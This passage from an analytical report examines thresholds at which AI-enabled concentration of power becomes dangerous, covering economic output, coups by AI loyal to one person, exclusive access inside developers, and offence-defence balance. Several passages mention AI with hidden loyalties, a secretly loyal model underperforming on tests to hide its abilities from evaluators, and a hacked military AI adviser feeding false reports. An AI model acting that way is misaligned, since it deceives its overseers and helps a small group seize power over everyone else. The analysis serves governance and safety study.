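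The model also has no explicit trade, although trade is central to Davidson's argument, and no third countries that could form alliances. It treats all production as a single good and assumes that AI can perfectly replace human labour. It does show that a lead can become self-reinforcing without a majority, because the two sides can start with equal incomes. If Sytsma is right, watching whether the gap is widening, and why, would give a better warning than waiting for anyone to reach 50%.

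### Growth that most economists do not expect

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth dramatically, even if it can do all human work. One reason is that tasks that remain slow or need people could hold back a whole economy, just as work other than coding limits how much AI can speed up research. Sytsma notes that economists usually assume technology makes human labour more productive without fully replacing it. An appendix to the RAND report relaxes the assumption that AI can perfectly replace human labour and finds that a lasting advantage is still possible, though its timing would probably change.

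Official forecasts give no indication that any country is nearing a majority of world output. The IMF expects the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, and the US economy to grow 2.3% in both years (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). The United States is therefore forecast to grow more slowly than the world despite its lead in AI. IMF projections keep its share of world output at about a quarter in 2030 (Voronoi, 2026, *The $150 Trillion Global Economy in 2030*). The consultancy Cebr forecasts that the United States, China and India will together produce 51% in 2040 (Voronoi, 2026, *The World Economy in 2040, in One Chart*).

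These forecasts are only weak evidence against a growth explosion, because they do not test for one. The IMF's forecast assumes that the boom in demand for AI will moderate. American officials are more optimistic. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) predicts that AI will transform the American economy, following 25 years in which many developing countries grew faster than the richest ones.

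Another RAND study, which simulates the years 2025 to 2045, suggests that adopting AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If only the United States got this boost, it would take nearly 30 years to reach half of world output. If it instead grew by 30% a year, a common definition of explosive growth, while everyone else grew by 3%, it would take less than five years.

### What it means to control output

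World output figures count production in the country where it happens, even if it is controlled from another country. Suppose a German factory sells machines for $100 million and pays $25 million to an American company whose AI designs the machines and runs the production line. The other $75 million goes to the factory's owners, workers and suppliers in Germany, so three-quarters of the output is German. The American company owns none of the factory, but its AI directs almost everything that happens there.

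The company's revenue would equal a quarter of this output. A monopolist's share could be much higher. Hadshar estimates that about half of world output, or $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. A company that supplied all the AI replacing those workers, at the same total price, would receive about half of world output without owning any factories. Competition between AI suppliers would push that price down, and customers might keep most of the gains.

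Revenue can also exaggerate a company's size. Walmart, for example, pays much of its revenue to suppliers, and the world total already includes their production. A fair comparison would count only the value Walmart adds.

Ownership gives firmer control than revenue. If the American company bought the German factory, it could keep the profits and decide what to make. But the German government could still tax, regulate or seize the factory. An owner controls a factory only as long as the local government enforces the owner's rights.

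For a danger threshold, it makes most sense to count the output that an actor could stop or redirect against the wishes of the producers' owners and the local government. No official statistics measure this. Counting everything that a company's AI directs would give the highest estimate of the company's share, but probably too high, because a manufacturer that can switch to another AI supplier tomorrow isn't under the company's control, however closely it follows the AI's advice.

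Even a clear majority by that standard would not automatically let its holder rule anyone. Davidson sets military questions aside, and Sytsma says that an economic advantage does not imply the ability to compel others by force. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's, but Russia's nuclear weapons prevent the United States from dictating to it. A much richer country might eventually build defences against those weapons, or buy the support of governments it could not coerce.

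Other countries would have to act before then, and they might have little time. If the United States had 40% of world output and was growing by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would pass 50% in about 21 months.

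## Independence from human cooperation

A company with most of the world's chips, or a country with most of the world's economic output, still needs people to fight, keep order and work for it, and those people can refuse. Some analysts therefore think an actor becomes dangerous once it can govern, fight and produce without the willing help of many people.

This threshold depends on whether an actor still needs people's cooperation, not on how much it holds compared with others. A small state with 1% of the world's compute would meet it if obedient machines ran its army, police and power stations, while a developer with 60% would not if its engineers could halt it by refusing to work. Every government in the world could become independent of its citizens at the same time, whereas only one actor at a time can hold a majority of the world's compute.

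### Why rulers have needed other people

In *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (1576), the French judge Étienne de La Boétie marvelled at "a million men serving in wretchedness" under one man, though no greater force compelled them. According to the summary in *The Politics of Obedience* (2008), a modern edition of the essay, he concluded that tyrants fall when people stop supporting them, so freedom comes from refusing to serve rather than from violence.

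Gene Sharp, a twentieth-century American theorist of nonviolent resistance, argues in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* that rulers depend on the cooperation of many groups and institutions. They need it to direct other people's behaviour, draw on human and material resources, punish disobedience and run a bureaucracy. In *Social Power and Political Freedom* he adds that a ruler weakens roughly in proportion to the help that people withdraw.

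Brian Martin's review essay *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* calls this the consent theory of power and notes that consent includes passive acquiescence. People who hate a government but do nothing about it still help keep it in place.

### The price of a coalition

Selectorate theory describes more exactly whose help a leader needs. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the selectorate as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the smallest group within it whose support keeps the leader in power. In a democracy the selectorate is the electorate, while in a dictatorship it may be a few thousand officers or party members.

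Suppose a leader can either divide $1,000 among supporters or spend it all on a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If the leader needs ten supporters, each would get $100 and prefer the payment. If the leader needs 100, the payment falls to $10 and they would prefer the public good. The two options are equal at 50 supporters. In a country of 1,000 people, the public good would be worth $20,000 in total, but a leader who needs only ten supporters does better by handing out the $1,000.

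A large selectorate can also keep supporters loyal, because those who desert to a challenger are less likely to get a place in the new leader's coalition. If the coalition has ten members and the selectorate has 1,000, their chance is only 1%, so they may stay with a leader who gives them little.

Replacing essential supporters with machines makes the coalition smaller. A leader who replaced 90 out of 100 would move from the case where public goods are the better way to keep support to the case where private favours are. The model always includes some coalition, but its logic suggests that without one, the leader could keep the whole $1,000 and a challenger would have nobody to win over.

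It is less clear how much coalition size explains in practice. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) argues that the theory's main statistical tests suffer from omitted variable bias, so some effects attributed to coalition size may have other causes. This criticism applies to the theory's claims about real governments, not to the arithmetic.

### Revenue that needs no taxpayers

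A government that wants to stay in power also needs money. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (2008), its revenue is

*R* + *N* × *r* × *f*(*g*)

Here *R* is income that requires little work from citizens, such as oil money or foreign aid. *N* is the number of taxpayers, *r* is the tax rate and *f*(*g*) is what each taxpayer produces, which rises with the supply of public goods, *g*. Some public goods, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, make people more productive but also help them organise a revolt.

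A government that suppresses these freedoms therefore loses tax revenue. If repression lowers output by 20%, a government that gets 90% of its money from taxpayers loses 18% of its revenue, while one that gets 10% from them loses only 2%. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's data, governments with plenty of oil money or aid tended to respond to the threat of revolution by cutting public goods and becoming more authoritarian. Governments without such income tended to provide more public goods and democratise.

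Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) argues that if AI does most of the work, governments and companies will lose their financial reason to invest in people's education, health and freedom. Governments could tax AI companies, and companies could buy labour from AI developers. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies. Oil states have a reason to develop other industries because oil eventually runs out, but states that rely on AI would not have this reason.

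The resource curse has important exceptions. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and is one of the world's richest and best-governed countries. Drago and Laine attribute this to the strong democracy and capable civil service that Norway had before it found oil. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are both autocracies and had similar resource income per person, but between 1971 and 2010 child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

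Part of the explanation for Oman is that its rulers faced credible threats of revolt and bought support with public services. They did not need their people's taxes, but they still needed their people to accept their rule. Drago and Laine expect AI to remove that need too, because a state could detect almost any threat early and use cheap autonomous drones against an uprising. If so, independent income is most dangerous when the state can also use force without its people's cooperation.

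### Machines loyal to one person

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, focuses on force. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, whose loyalty they must earn and keep. A leader could replace all of these people with AI systems that have what the report calls singular loyalty, meaning that they obey only one person or a small group. A leader who took power with human allies could then replace those allies too.

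Leaders could get such systems without an openly illegal plan. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. Forethought also warns that AI systems could have hidden loyalties to someone outside the official chain of command.

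Stead and Hobbs distinguish two ways in which power becomes entrenched when leaders stop depending on other people. "Unitary leadership" means a head of state or company leader no longer needs the generals, senior officials, board members or executives who could remove them. "Human redundancy" means ordinary people lose the leverage they get from their work, spending, military service and cooperation with government. The first corresponds to the winning coalition in selectorate theory, and the second to the obedience that Sharp describes.

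Rulers could stop needing the cooperation of the wider population while still needing that of other elites, or the reverse. A junta might automate its soldiers while its generals still shared power. A president might replace every senior official with AI but still need millions of workers to keep the economy going. A general strike could stop the president but might do little to the junta if the junta also had oil money.

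### Disempowerment without a ruler

People could also lose their leverage without anyone planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought, so they have worked less well when people were neglected. As AI takes over the work, that need disappears and people's deliberate influence weakens.

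Kulveit and colleagues say that states depend on people to pay taxes, to serve in security forces, where they can refuse orders, and to write, interpret and apply the law. Each government or company has reasons to replace people with AI, because those that keep them may lose out to competitors. Companies that profit from this can spend their gains on influencing policy and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

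This is a difficult case for a danger threshold, which is supposed to apply to an actor. At the end of the process, elected politicians might still hold office but rely on AI to recommend, draft and carry out laws. The state would no longer depend on its citizens, but no person would have gained the power the citizens lost.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts show society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But people interpret what is happening and react, often before it is complete, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause the failure. Jedlička expects that the anticipation of very advanced AI will itself provoke conflict, which could slow, divert or reverse the adoption of such AI.

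That is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win. It also suggests that timing matters a great deal, because a strike against automation can succeed while employers still need the strikers but will achieve much less afterwards.

### Six premises

Taken together, these works support an argument with six premises, some much better established than others.

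1. **Rulers have always needed many people.** The historical evidence for this is strong. Large projects have needed many people too: the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, as Hadshar notes.
2. **Those people can refuse, and this limits what rulers do.** Oman's rulers seem to have acted on this fear. La Boétie's puzzle is that people often obey anyway, so the limit is real but unreliable.
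3. **AI and robots will be able to do the same work.** This is a forecast. Forethought says that the capabilities it has in mind are far beyond those of the systems available when it wrote.
4. **The machines will obey the actor.** This depends on how developers train them and on who decides what they may refuse.
5. **The actor will replace people with them.** Military and commercial competition push in this direction, though laws and public opposition could prevent it.
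6. **Nothing else will stop the actor.** Courts and elections may not, if machines enforce their decisions. Foreign governments or rival developers still might.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. If military robots refused illegal orders more reliably than soldiers do, automation would make a coup harder. Forethought recommends training AI to follow the law and ensuring that no single person can direct enough military systems to seize power. But it points out that in a constitutional crisis, different authorities may disagree about what the law is.

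### A few battalions

An actor may not need full independence from human cooperation to take power. Over 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and Forethought notes that some needed only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a small force can carry out a coup. Most soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so they support whoever they expect to win. A small force can therefore succeed if everyone else believes it already has. Davidson thinks 10% of the military would be enough if the other 90% did nothing.

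The plotters' force only has to outnumber the part of the army that would fight it. If all units are equally strong, 10% can defeat the 5% that resist while 85% wait to see what happens. An actor could therefore become dangerous after automating a small part of its forces. Military AI that did nothing whenever the legal position was unclear could also help the plotters by standing aside like the 85%, even though that design seems cautious.

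Keeping power is harder than taking it. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back to a more democratic one because the country could not function well while so many discontented people were unwilling to cooperate. With sufficiently advanced AI, the officers might have replaced those people. Partial automation of the armed forces may therefore be enough to seize power, but keeping it against the wishes of almost everyone would require something closer to full independence from human cooperation.

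### What has to be automated first

If this is right, an actor first needs part of the army to be loyal, because it can then make other people work under threat, as many dictators have done. It needs loyal police soon afterwards, because coercing a whole population takes far more supervision than seizing a capital. It can wait a little longer for loyal civil servants, but not much longer, because Kulveit and colleagues point out that even basic functions such as collecting taxes rely on widespread voluntary compliance.

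A government replacing human workers with AI could probably leave supply chains until last, because a robot army with a year's worth of spare parts can outlast a six-month strike by the people who make those parts. But the government could not easily threaten workers abroad. If it needed new lithography machines, it would still depend on ASML and its Dutch engineers, unless it could build its own or manage with the chips it had.

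Data centres are a special case because the AI systems in the other four domains may run on them. A government that replaces its soldiers with rented AI depends on the developer instead. Stead and Hobbs call the recent dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon a warning shot. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

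One reading of the dispute is that a developer that can refuse a government is a check on it, as a general reluctant to follow orders would be. Another is that the government's power may come to depend on the developer, a small group that voters did not choose.

No country can yet run any of the five domains without people. The table shows what people in each domain could do by refusing to work, and gives some evidence of how far automation has gone.

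| Domain | Effect if people refuse | How far automation has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Army | The ruler has no force to use | In April 2025 military AI only followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for obeying the law, according to Forethought |
| Police | Protests can spread | Stead and Hobbs still describe automated law enforcement as a possibility in 2026 |
| Administration | Taxes and laws go unenforced | AI was drafting contracts and analysing legal documents by January 2025, but Kulveit and colleagues describe AI judges as a future prospect |
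| Supply chains | Repairs and production stop once stocks run out | Robots that match people at all physical tasks still need significant technical progress, according to Forethought |
| Data centres | AI systems in every domain could stop | No public evidence shows that any developer can do without its researchers |

Concentration in chips and data centres differs from automation, and can even give workers more leverage. TSMC dominates production of advanced chips but needs its employees to make them, so a strike there would affect the whole world.

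### Degrees, secrecy and delay

Sharp's account makes it hard to locate the threshold. If rulers weaken in proportion to the help they lose, their independence grows gradually as they replace more of that help. In the $1,000 example, the leader's best choice changes at 50 supporters, but nobody knows the equivalent number for a real country, and "many people" could mean thousands or millions.

Independence is also hard to observe. A government might keep its soldiers on the payroll long after it could manage without them, and nobody would find out until the soldiers refused an order. Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of revenue in OECD countries, most of which are rich democracies. Drago and Laine would take a shift towards the revenue mix of Norway or Saudi Arabia, which gets 75% of its revenue from oil, as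 a sign that the intelligence curse had begun. But this indicator would give false alarms, because it groups Norway, a democracy, with Saudi Arabia.

A more direct sign would be the number of people who have to go along with an illegal order before a person or machine carries it out. Inspectors could check this from command rules and software permissions if a government let them, but the governments that most needed inspection would be the least likely to agree.

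Full independence would also come too late to serve as a warning. An actor that no longer needed anyone could ignore protests, strikes and court orders, and the example of the few battalions suggests that it might have taken power well before then. To give warning in time, the condition would have to be met as soon as people lost the ability to refuse cooperation in any one domain.

### What the other thresholds leave out

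Despite these problems, the cooperation condition explains why the other thresholds might matter. Crossing them can reduce the number of people an actor needs, and the danger to people within its reach grows as that number falls. A majority of the world's compute does not by itself stop police from entering a data centre, but it becomes more dangerous if it supplies enough AI labour to replace them. A developer that automates AI research no longer depends on scientists who could resign in protest, and a government with a very large income no longer depends on its taxpayers.

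The condition explains much less of the danger to people in other countries. The American-led coalition that defeated Iraq in 1991 had hundreds of thousands of willing soldiers. A democracy with a decisive lead in AI could likewise dominate the rest of the world with the enthusiastic help of its own citizens. Foreigners could not stop it by withdrawing their cooperation, because it would not depend on them.

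## Concentration of control inside one developer

Most of the proposed thresholds treat an actor as a single unit, so for a company they don't measure how many people inside it direct its AI. A developer's market share, compute share and lead over its rivals are the same whether thousands of employees can use its best model or only the chief executive can.

Antitrust thresholds do not measure how control is distributed inside a company. Suppose five developers each have 20% of the market and 20% of the compute. Each is well below 40%, the market share under which the European Commission considers dominance unlikely. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 2,000, which is above the 1,800 at which American officials start to worry about mergers, but 2,000 is the lowest possible value for five firms. In four of the companies, hundreds of researchers use the strongest unreleased model every day. In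 the fifth, only the chief executive can use it, and it is six months ahead of anything the other four have.

If the chief executive uses a tenth of the company's chips for private projects, those chips make up only 2% of the five developers' compute. But a tenth of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would be 0.19 gigawatts. By Dwarkesh Patel's guess, that could do the work of 190,000 white-collar employees once models can fully do such jobs, which is more people than anyone could hire in secret.

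The example depends partly on the six-month lead. For a person inside a developer, the relevant lead is over whoever might stop that person. Judges, legislators and police officers mostly have to rely on models that developers have released. If all five developers had equally good models, the chief executive would have no advantage over the other four, but all five could still be six months ahead of every institution that is supposed to keep them in check.

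### Fewer projects, then fewer people

Forethought calls this danger "exclusive access", meaning that only a few people can use the most capable AI. Its report on AI-enabled coups treats exclusive access separately from the loyalty of automated armies and administrations, because it could help someone take power even without automated armies. A president or general could use the AI to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons.

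In the AXRP interview, Davidson applies this to slow coups, in which a head of state removes one check after another. Both sides manoeuvre a lot in this power struggle, and a leader who has powerful AI and can deny it to opponents gains a large advantage. If both sides had equally good AI, they could still keep each other in check.

Forethought expects access to frontier AI to narrow in two steps, starting with a fall in the number of frontier projects. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had topped the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Training runs are becoming too expensive for most organisations, the first developer to automate its research may leave the others behind, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security reasons.

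Later evidence for this step is mixed. The best open-weight model was only about three months behind the leaders, and it came from a developer outside those three. But the second step, in which fewer people inside each project can use its best AI, could happen even if the number of projects stayed the same.

One cause of the second step is that restricting a dangerous ability can leave it with the few people best placed to abuse it. When Forethought was writing, a developer's employees could use versions of its models with few safeguards, and the public got more limited versions some months later. As models become better at hacking or weapons design, developers have good reason to withhold those abilities from most of their own staff. But chief executives may exempt themselves, arguing that unmonitored access makes them more productive, and heads of state can cite national security.

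The other cause is that AI replaces the research staff. Researchers have access to the best models because they need them for their work. Once AI does that work, a few executives could direct it alone, and they could end up in that position without plotting to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's stock-market filing to mean that the core of its business plan is AI that builds better AI.

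Exclusive access to a model might be hardest to detect when it is most complete. Employees who lose access to the model but keep their jobs may still notice what their boss is doing with it, and replacing them removes that safeguard. Forethought adds that a small group could order a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests, which would hide its real abilities from outside evaluators.

### What outsiders could count

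Four facts about a developer would indicate how concentrated its control is:

- how many people can use its strongest unreleased model, and whether anyone checks what they do with it
- how many chips one person can reassign without a second person's approval
- how long the company uses a model before releasing it
- who can dismiss the board and the chief executive

Access to a large model is of little use without many chips, because a chief executive with only a few hundred can run just a few copies. Goodman objects that Mark Zuckerberg's plan to give everyone superintelligence leaves companies such as Meta to decide how much compute each person gets.

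The delay before release already runs to months, according to Forethought, and like any other lead it matters more as progress speeds up.

Only the power to dismiss the board is routinely public, because American companies must disclose voting rights when they sell shares on the stock market. Outsiders usually learn about the other powers only if a developer chooses to tell them.

### Votes at four developers

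Zuckerberg controls about 13% of Meta's shares, but nearly all of his carry ten votes each. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) puts his voting power at 60.8%. In May, shareholders voted on an outside proposal about this structure, which Barchart reports they rejected along with the other outside proposals. The other shareholders together have 39.2% of the votes, so they could not have passed it without him.

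Elon Musk's hold on SpaceX, which acquired the AI developer xAI in February 2026, is stronger still. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put his voting power at 85.1% before the company's listing. Under SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a special class of shares elects a majority of the board. The investors' association CII (2026) objected that this right would last as long as one such share existed. Only the same class can remove Musk as chief executive, and he controls its votes, so he would have to vote against himself to lose the job, as critics noted in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026).

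No individual has that kind of control at Anthropic, which listed in November. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. The general vote elects the other three, and the seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of that vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares carry no general vote.

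Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as independent and financially disinterested. They choose their own successors and can remove the directors they elect, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that they have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. The trustees could act against a chief executive who was using a model alone only if they found out.

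Mowshowitz adds that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. If AI replaced most of the employees, presumably fewer people would decide disputes between the founders and the trust.

Formal powers can fail in practice. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but reversed its decision after nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that its nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, would appoint the directors of the for-profit company and could remove them. That power is strong on paper, but it could fail in practice as the board's power to fire Altman did.

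The employees decided that dispute because OpenAI couldn't function without them. If AI had been able to do their work, their threat would have meant little. Whoever could give the AI orders would have decided whether Altman stayed, and that could have been the board or Altman himself.

Voting rights are also a poor guide to who uses the models. Zuckerberg and Musk may share access with hundreds of engineers, while an executive at a company with a more balanced board could be the only person using a model.

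### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

In spring 2026 Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos, too dangerous for public release because it was so good at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could discover and exploit software weaknesses by itself and carry out multi-stage attacks. Anthropic limited access to its own staff, a few customers and the members of Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase. The members use Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in important systems before attackers can exploit them. Suzuki Shoten's *Reading Anthropic's IPO Setup* cites an April Reuters report that the US government was preparing to give federal agencies a version too.

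On one reading, this was responsible because defenders needed a head start. Other developers would soon have similar models, and the best open-weight models trail by only six or seven months in cybersecurity. A year earlier, Forethought had similarly advised developers to share hacking capabilities first with organisations that secure critical systems. Glasswing also gave more people access to Mythos than they would have had if Anthropic had kept it to itself.

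On the other reading, a private company decided which infrastructure was important enough to protect and whom it could trust with a powerful weapon. It had no law or agreed standard to follow. A hospital network or foreign government outside the project had to wait and had no right of appeal. A country that needs an American company's permission to defend its own networks properly has lost some of its independence.

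The concentration was real, but it was spread over many organisations and will probably be temporary. It could last longer if Anthropic or another developer kept extending the restrictions. There would be pressure to do so, because Anthropic has said that defending the world's computer systems might take years. If it took two years and rivals caught up in seven months, the head start would cover less than a third of the time needed.

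Forethought makes its advice conditional on several parties monitoring how people use such a model. Anyone who finds a weakness can quietly exploit it instead of repairing it, and that applies to Anthropic's executives as much as to its partners. Publishing who monitors Anthropic's own use of Mythos would do more to address the second reading than adding partners.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

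Anthropic sought limits on military use of Claude, which led the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. In seeking those limits, Anthropic was choosing who could use its models and for what.

Two courts have ruled on parallel supply chain risk designations made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

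In Weber's terms, neither the state nor Anthropic has imperative control over the other, because neither can give an order and count on obedience. Either side can appear to have won the dispute. The designation penalised Anthropic but didn't order it to drop its conditions, and less than two months after losing the appeal the company raised about $117 billion from its share sales. But the state could punish a developer that refused its terms, and Anthropic responded by going to court, where judges appointed by the state decide.

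The government can shut out one developer without losing much as long as others sell models that are nearly as good. If Anthropic were two years ahead of everyone else, shutting it out could leave the armed forces with much worse AI than an adversary that had stolen or copied Claude. The government might then settle the same dispute by accepting the company's terms.

The appeals court's majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The worry is reasonable, and Forethought shares it, because a developer could build a hidden loyalty into military AI. But every developer can influence the models it trains, so replacing Anthropic with another company only changes who poses the risk. Forethought proposes that armed forces buy AI from several independent developers, under contracts that let both the company and the government veto especially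 dangerous uses. If only the government had a veto, the power to refuse would pass from a chief executive to a president or a few generals, who might be just as hard to restrain.

### Limits without numbers

Forethought's recommendations on access differ by capability, because making everything public would help terrorists as well as honest officials.

| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
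| Weapons research | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing the work |
| Hacking | Organisations that secure critical systems first, and others later |
| AI research | The developer's employees and auditors |
| Strategy | The public, or at least staff, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

Forethought also wants security rules that apply to the most senior executives. For example, a developer could require several people's permission before anyone used a model without safeguards, and keep separate human teams in charge of different stages of development even after AI could do all the work. For military AI, its main rule is that no single person should direct enough systems to stage a coup. Officers could each command a small group of systems, or orders to large groups could require approval from several people, with a court able to veto unlawful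 orders.

None of these limits is numerical. Forethought doesn't specify how many parties should have access or how many machines would be enough for a coup. Davidson comes closest, saying that 10% of the military could be enough if the rest did nothing, but he offers this as an illustration, not a legal limit. Nobody else appears to have proposed a numerical limit.

Requiring several people to approve an order gives less protection if they do not decide independently. Suppose an order needs approval from five officers, each with a 20% chance of going along with a coup. If they decide independently, the chance that all five approve is about 1 in 3,000. If they all follow advice from the same AI system, they in effect make a single decision, and the chance is 1 in 5. It is higher still if the plotter controls the system, as in a Forethought scenario where a few officers hack the AI adviser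 that most of the military uses and make it report that the coup has already succeeded. An inspector would therefore need to know how many signatures the order requires, who appointed each officer, and whose AI they consult.

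## Relative share or absolute capability

The danger of exclusive control over an AI depends on what the AI can do and what other people can use to counter it. A chief executive with sole access to a useless model, for example, is not a threat. Analysts who propose danger thresholds disagree about which factor matters more.

On the relative view, danger comes from having much more power than others. Weber defined power by the resistance it can overcome, so an actor becomes more dangerous when its opponents get weaker, even if its own AI stays the same. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes an extreme case, in which a country or coalition becomes a de facto world government because it is much more powerful than the rest of the world combined.

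On the absolute view, AI is dangerous when it can do certain things, regardless of what AI others have. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers whether some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governments became far better at policing and cooperation. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Giving everyone an equal supply of these bombs would not make anyone safer.

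The two views can lead to opposite policies. Suppose each actor with a dangerous capability has an independent 2% chance of using it each year. The chance that at least one uses it in a given year is 11% with six such actors and 70% with 60. Spreading the capability from six actors to 60 would be a disaster on the absolute view, but on the relative view it might be the best protection against domination by one of the six.

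### Two extreme cases

Suppose one company had held 95% of the world's AI in 2019, when, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note, the best language models were barely coherent. Its models couldn't have run a police force or designed a weapon, so no government would have had to fear the company, even though its share was far above half. Share alone is therefore not enough to make control dangerous. A defender of the relative view can reply that the share would have become dangerous as AI improved, but that reply also depends on capability.

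Suppose six states have equally good AI, and each can use it to disable a modern army within hours. Each has about 17% of total AI capability and no lead over its rivals. People in every other country would still have good reason to worry, because any of the six could overpower them. It is harder to say whether the six could hold each other in check, and knowing that their shares are equal isn't enough to tell.

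### Offence and defence

Whether a threshold should measure relative share or absolute capability depends largely on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) cites a standard definition under which the balance is 3 to 1 if a state must spend $3 million to defeat an opponent that has spent $1 million on defence.

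If attackers must invest *k* times as much as defenders, an actor with a share *s* of all military AI can defeat everyone else combined when *s* > *k*/(1 + *k*). That share is 75% if *k* is 3 and 50% if *k* is 1, so a threshold of half assumes that neither attackers nor defenders have an advantage. If attackers need less than a fifth of what defenders invest, each of the six equal states could defeat the other five together.

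Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the balance can also change as both sides invest more. One of their models covers zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. If a system has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and repairs *D*, the expected number of zero-days is

min(*A*, *N*) × (*N* − min(*D*, *N*)) / *N*

If software has 100 flaws and an attacker and a defender each find ten, the attacker has nine zero-days on average, meaning flaws the defender has missed. The average rises to 25 if each finds 50, then falls to nine if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100. Two equal opponents are therefore most dangerous to each other at a middling level of ability. Once the defender has found every flaw, even an attacker with ten times its ability gains nothing from that lead.

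The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers add them all the time. It also assumes that the two sides search independently. If automated tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than the formula predicts.

Missiles probably follow a different pattern, because defenders can't fill the sky with interceptors. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping one missile, a ship with ten interceptors facing ten accurate missiles takes one hit on average, and a ship with 1,000 interceptors facing 1,000 missiles takes 100 hits. Garfinkel and Dafoe think a large enough swarm of defensive drones might block every approach to a target. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that building a swarm currently costs much less than protecting against one.

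Biology may favour attackers even more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage there and that AI may increase that advantage. Equal holdings of AI could therefore be a good check in cybersecurity but a poor one in biological weapons.

One side may also gain a great deal by striking first. Bostrom notes that by the mid-1960s both Cold War superpowers could retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack, and nuclear strategists widely believe that this made their standoff more stable. Submarines were especially important because an attacker could not find them all. If they had been easy to track, each side would have had a strong reason to attack before the other did. Even six equally matched states would have that reason if their AI could disable each other's forces without warning.

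Hendrycks and colleagues add that the superpowers had to maintain this deterrence deliberately. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the two countries limited their own missile defences so that both would remain vulnerable. Good defences can therefore be destabilising too, if they let an attacker escape retaliation.

A bigger advantage for attackers does not always leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that an intermediate advantage is worst, because states must arm heavily to deter attacks and the wars that do occur are large. When attackers have a great advantage, wars are smaller and quicker. But this would do little to reassure someone who worries about domination, because they fear a quick, easy conquest.

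### A floor and a gap

Many analysts in effect hold that danger requires both a minimum level of AI capability and a gap between whoever controls the AI and everyone else. In its work on coups, for example, Forethought sets the minimum at AI that surpasses top human experts in areas critical for seizing power. The gap is exclusive access to such AI, and Forethought considers the danger greater if one project is far ahead of the rest.

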